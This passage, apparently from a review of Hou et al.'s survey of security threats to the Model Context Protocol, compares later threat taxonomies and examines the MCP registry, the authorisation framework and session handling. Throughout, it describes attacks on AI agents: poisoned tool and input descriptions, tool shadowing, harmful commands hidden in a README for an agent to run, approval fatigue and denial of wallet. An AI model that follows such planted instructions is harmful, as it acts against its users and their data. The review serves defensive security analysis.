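Privilege persistence can occur when a server loads new code without closing its connections or rechecking its credentials. A cancelled key may then keep working. The only incident Hou and colleagues cite involved Microsoft's Azure Active Directory, so they haven't shown that the problem occurs with MCP servers. Their remedy, cancelling old credentials everywhere during an update and giving new ones an expiry date, is sensible anyway. Users who remove a server should also revoke its key at the service that issued it, because deleting the program doesn't cancel the key.

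Configuration drift can start when someone loosens a folder's permissions to fix a problem and never restores them. On a personal computer this usually affects one user, but on a shared server it can expose many customers' data. Kraishan's census doesn't measure this threat, since it covers what developers publish rather than how people configure their own copies.

Hou et al. recommend testing each change before it takes effect, recording who made it and why, and having a second person approve it. A company can do all of this, but someone running a server alone has no one else to approve changes and would instead have to compare the settings with a saved copy from time to time. The test they suggest for a change to a database's address is also too weak. They would run a query to confirm that the connection is still secure, but an attacker's database could answer the query too.

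### Logs and audits

Finally, Hou et al. recommend logging each tool call with its time and a summary of the result, and searching the logs for signs of trouble such as repeated failed logins. Logging is one of the few measures that could expose a harmful chain of permitted calls, though usually only after the damage is done. The logs themselves need protection, as Trail of Bits showed when it found readable chat logs in Cursor and Windsurf.

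A malicious server can also omit the theft from its own logs, so records kept elsewhere are the most useful. Koi advised people who had used postmark-mcp to search their email logs for the hidden recipient.

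## How the survey has been used, criticised and overtaken

Other researchers have used the survey mainly as a source of names and categories for threats, and seldom as evidence that an attack works. Some of their criticism applies more to the first version than to the revised one. But the revised version has a serious error of its own, because its description of authentication was already out of date when Hou and colleagues posted it.

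### What later work took from it

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides the threats to MCP into 38 categories and lists its sources for each. It cites the survey for seven of them.

One of the seven is cross-server tool shadowing, which Shen et al. define as overriding another server's tool through a name conflict. The survey's definition is broader, since its own example involves no shared name. Shen et al. use sandbox escape in the stricter sense of code that breaks out of its container. The revised survey had loosened that meaning.

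Shen et al.'s identity spoofing category has a weaker link to the survey. They derive it from the survey's category of malicious users, but the attackers they describe publish servers under lookalike names, and the survey classes such people as malicious developers.

They credit other sources for tool poisoning, preference manipulation, rug pulls and credential theft, although the survey covers all four. They also kept a threat only if someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in practice. Their evidence came from a vulnerability database, security advisories, reports about server directories, and other groups' demonstrations, but not the survey's.

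Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, built a toolkit covering 31 types of attack on MCP. In their comparison with earlier work, they mark at least five of these as already described in the survey, including installer spoofing and sandbox escape. They were evidently working from the survey's first version, because they don't credit the survey with rug pulls, shadowing, preference manipulation or token theft, all of which are in the revised version.

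*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) still used the old framework, describing the server lifecycle as creation, operation and update. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) described their December paper, *Systematization of Knowledge*, as, to their knowledge, the first academic survey to systematise MCP's risks, but Hou and colleagues had posted theirs eight months earlier.

### Is the survey only theoretical?

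Guo and colleagues write that the survey "remains theoretical without practical exploit implementations". This was a fair criticism of the first version. The revised version includes example servers and printed sessions, although some of them are weak.

A better objection is that Hou et al. measured no attacks on systems people use. They partly concede this by leaving success rates to future work. The survey therefore does little to help readers decide which of the sixteen threats to deal with first.

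Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest a rough ranking of attacks. Attacks through files were more likely to succeed than attacks that ran code, because the agents tested could carry out file operations without the user's confirmation but usually needed approval to run code. An attacker can also combine the two by hiding harmful commands in an ordinary-looking file, such as a project's README, for the agent to run later.

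Even Guo et al.'s toolkit has gaps. They give no score for installer spoofing, and explain that some attacks would have required a listing in a server market or changes to an installer's code. The survey cites no actual case of installer spoofing either, so the threat is plausible, but neither work offers much evidence for it.

### Who should stop each threat

Rostamzadeh and colleagues criticise research on MCP security more broadly for cataloguing attacks without establishing which component should stop them. They assign each attack to one of six layers: the model's provider, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, or the registries and supply chain. The primary layer is the earliest point at which someone has enough authority and information to prevent the attack. A secondary layer limits the damage if prevention fails. They found that existing defences concentrate on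 tools and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain.

The survey isn't among the six works in their comparison table, so the criticism applies to it only by extension. Hou and colleagues' recommendations also partly answer the criticism, because they often specify who should act. For example, Hou and colleagues want developers to validate a server's capabilities and a second maintainer to approve configuration changes.

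The survey is sometimes vague about which component should carry out a defence. Hou et al. say "the MCP host or client" should inspect commands, without choosing between them. For cross-server shadowing, they want the "MCP runtime" to keep tools separate, but their description of the architecture has no component by that name. They distinguish a main defence from a fallback for command injection, but don't do so consistently.

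Arranging the advice by phase creates a bigger problem. All seven threats in the creation phase come from malicious developers, yet the recommendations for that phase are addressed to developers, and someone who intends to poison a tool description won't follow them. The recommended checks can help honest developers avoid mistakes, but they would stop a malicious one only if a directory or host enforced them.

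### Threats in the wrong category

Two more problems come from comparing the taxonomy with its own definitions, rather than from any published critique. Hou et al. count "security flaws" as one of four attacker types, but an outdated version or a loosened setting is a weakness that a malicious user or an outsider could exploit, not an attacker. An attack on an outdated server therefore belongs in two categories.

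The other problem is the classification of tool chaining abuse, which Hou et al. define as happening "without explicit malicious code or user intent" but list under malicious users. Someone who runs servers on a laptop that nobody else uses might reasonably skip all four threats in that category. They would then miss tool chaining abuse and credential theft, both of which can affect a computer with one honest user.

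It would help to separate security threats, which involve an adversary, from safety hazards, in which a system does harm without one, as Gaire and colleagues do. In one of their examples of a hazard, a model makes up a tool's inputs and sends private data to a public log. A harmful chain of calls that nobody intended would also be a safety hazard. Gaire et al. acknowledge that the two categories can overlap, since an attacker's document may lead a model to treat deleting a database as permitted.

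### What a longer list adds

| Taxonomy | Entries | How it sorts them |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 16 | By attacker type and by the stage at which the threat originates |
| Guo and colleagues | 31 | By route: tool descriptions (15), outside content and dependencies (3), malicious users (7), general weaknesses of language models (6) |
| Shen and colleagues | 38 | By the kind of countermeasure needed |

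Guo et al.'s list is longer than the survey's but doesn't necessarily cover more. It has separate entries for adding, deleting, modifying and reading files, which the survey would treat as different uses of a poisoned description. Separate entries are still useful for choosing defences, because read-only access blocks the first three but not the fourth. The list also includes hallucination, which is a model's mistake rather than an attack.

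Some of Shen and colleagues' finer distinctions are useful in practice. For example, the researchers separate instructions in a tool's main description from instructions in the descriptions of its individual inputs. A scanner that checked only the main description would miss the second kind.

They also include categories that the survey lacks. One is approval fatigue, in which a user who sees too many requests starts approving them without reading them. This matters because much advice about MCP, including the survey's, relies on the user's confirmation. Another is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill by trapping the model in a loop of paid calls.

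One of the incidents Shen et al. cite doesn't fit neatly into the survey. A flaw in mcp-remote, a client package, let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by supplying a crafted web address during login. They report that it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. The survey's entry on command injection covers malicious code inside a server, but this flaw was in the client.

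Some of the 38 categories are hard to tell apart. In both resource content poisoning and indirect prompt injection, a tool fetches outside content that contains instructions to the model. The list also has no category for outdated versions or configuration drift. The survey covers both because it follows a server into maintenance, which is an advantage of organising threats by lifecycle.

### The registry, packages and names

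Hou and colleagues asked MCP's maintainers for a central registry, a standard package format and cryptographic signatures. They repeat the request for a registry in the revised version, although they mention in a table note that an official one already existed in preview. It had launched on 8 September, a month before the revised version appeared (Model Context Protocol's maintainers, 2025).

The registry stores information about servers and checks claims to a name through the internet's domain name system. Anyone can report an entry for spam, malicious code or impersonation, and the maintainers can remove it. These measures give users better evidence of who published a server but no assurance that its code is safe, since Kraishan found flaws in registered servers.

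In mid-2026, the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still described the registry as a preview and warned that its data might be reset. The registry's charter, dated April 2026, gives no date for the general release of the registry's programming interface, and the Model Context Protocol blog had not announced the release by November.

The maintainers have made more progress on packaging than on verification. In 2025 they adopted a bundle format, .mcpb, that lets users install a local server with one click in any compatible application. In March 2026, Shen et al. still reported that clients had no way to check whether a tool's description or code had changed since the user authorised it.

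The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 changelog lists new guidance for naming tools. Two servers can still give their tools the same name, so hosts must distinguish between tools from different servers.

### The mistake about authentication

Both versions of the survey wrongly state that MCP lacks a standard framework for authentication and authorisation. The protocol's March 2025 changelog lists one based on OAuth 2.1, which the maintainers added on 26 March, four days before the first version appeared.

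The four-day gap reasonably excuses the first version, but not the October one. By then, the maintainers had also required clients to specify which server they wanted a token for. This rule, listed in the Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog, was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Hou et al. recommend enforcing this kind of limit but don't mention that the protocol already had a rule about it.

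Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure. When a client contacts a protected server without a token, the server refuses the request and gives the location of its login details. The client uses these to find an authorisation server, which may belong to another organisation, and opens the user's browser so the user can approve access. The client then receives a token and must include it in every request. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for it and must not accept or pass on any other.

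Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships can span several systems and organisations. The client therefore also has to check that the login response names the authorisation server it chose, if that server supplies the information.

Hou et al. would have been more accurate to criticise the authorisation framework for being optional, since a developer can leave it out and still comply with the specification. It also applies only to servers reached over HTTP. Local servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, so the survey's warning about keys in plain-text settings files still applies to them.

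Many developers leave out authentication. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's article, cites a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which 40.55% of 7,973 live remote servers exposed tools without authentication. This is well above the 23% in Padilla's July scan, which examined a different set of servers.

### Withdrawing old rights

Hou et al. suggested adding session expiry times and revocation events to the protocol so that old access rights would not survive an update. In July 2026, the maintainers instead removed protocol sessions entirely (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). On servers that use the authorisation framework, every request now needs a valid token, so a client can't keep its access just by keeping an old connection open. How soon a cancelled token stops working still depends partly on the authorisation server, whose implementation the specification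 doesn't define.

Permissions can also accumulate. If a task needs an extra permission, the specification recommends that the client request it together with those it requested earlier. This preserves access that other tasks need, but a permission requested for one task can remain after that task is done. Companies can also control access to servers with an extension that lets them grant it centrally through their own identity provider.

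The July 2026 specification remains current. The Model Context Protocol blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next one.
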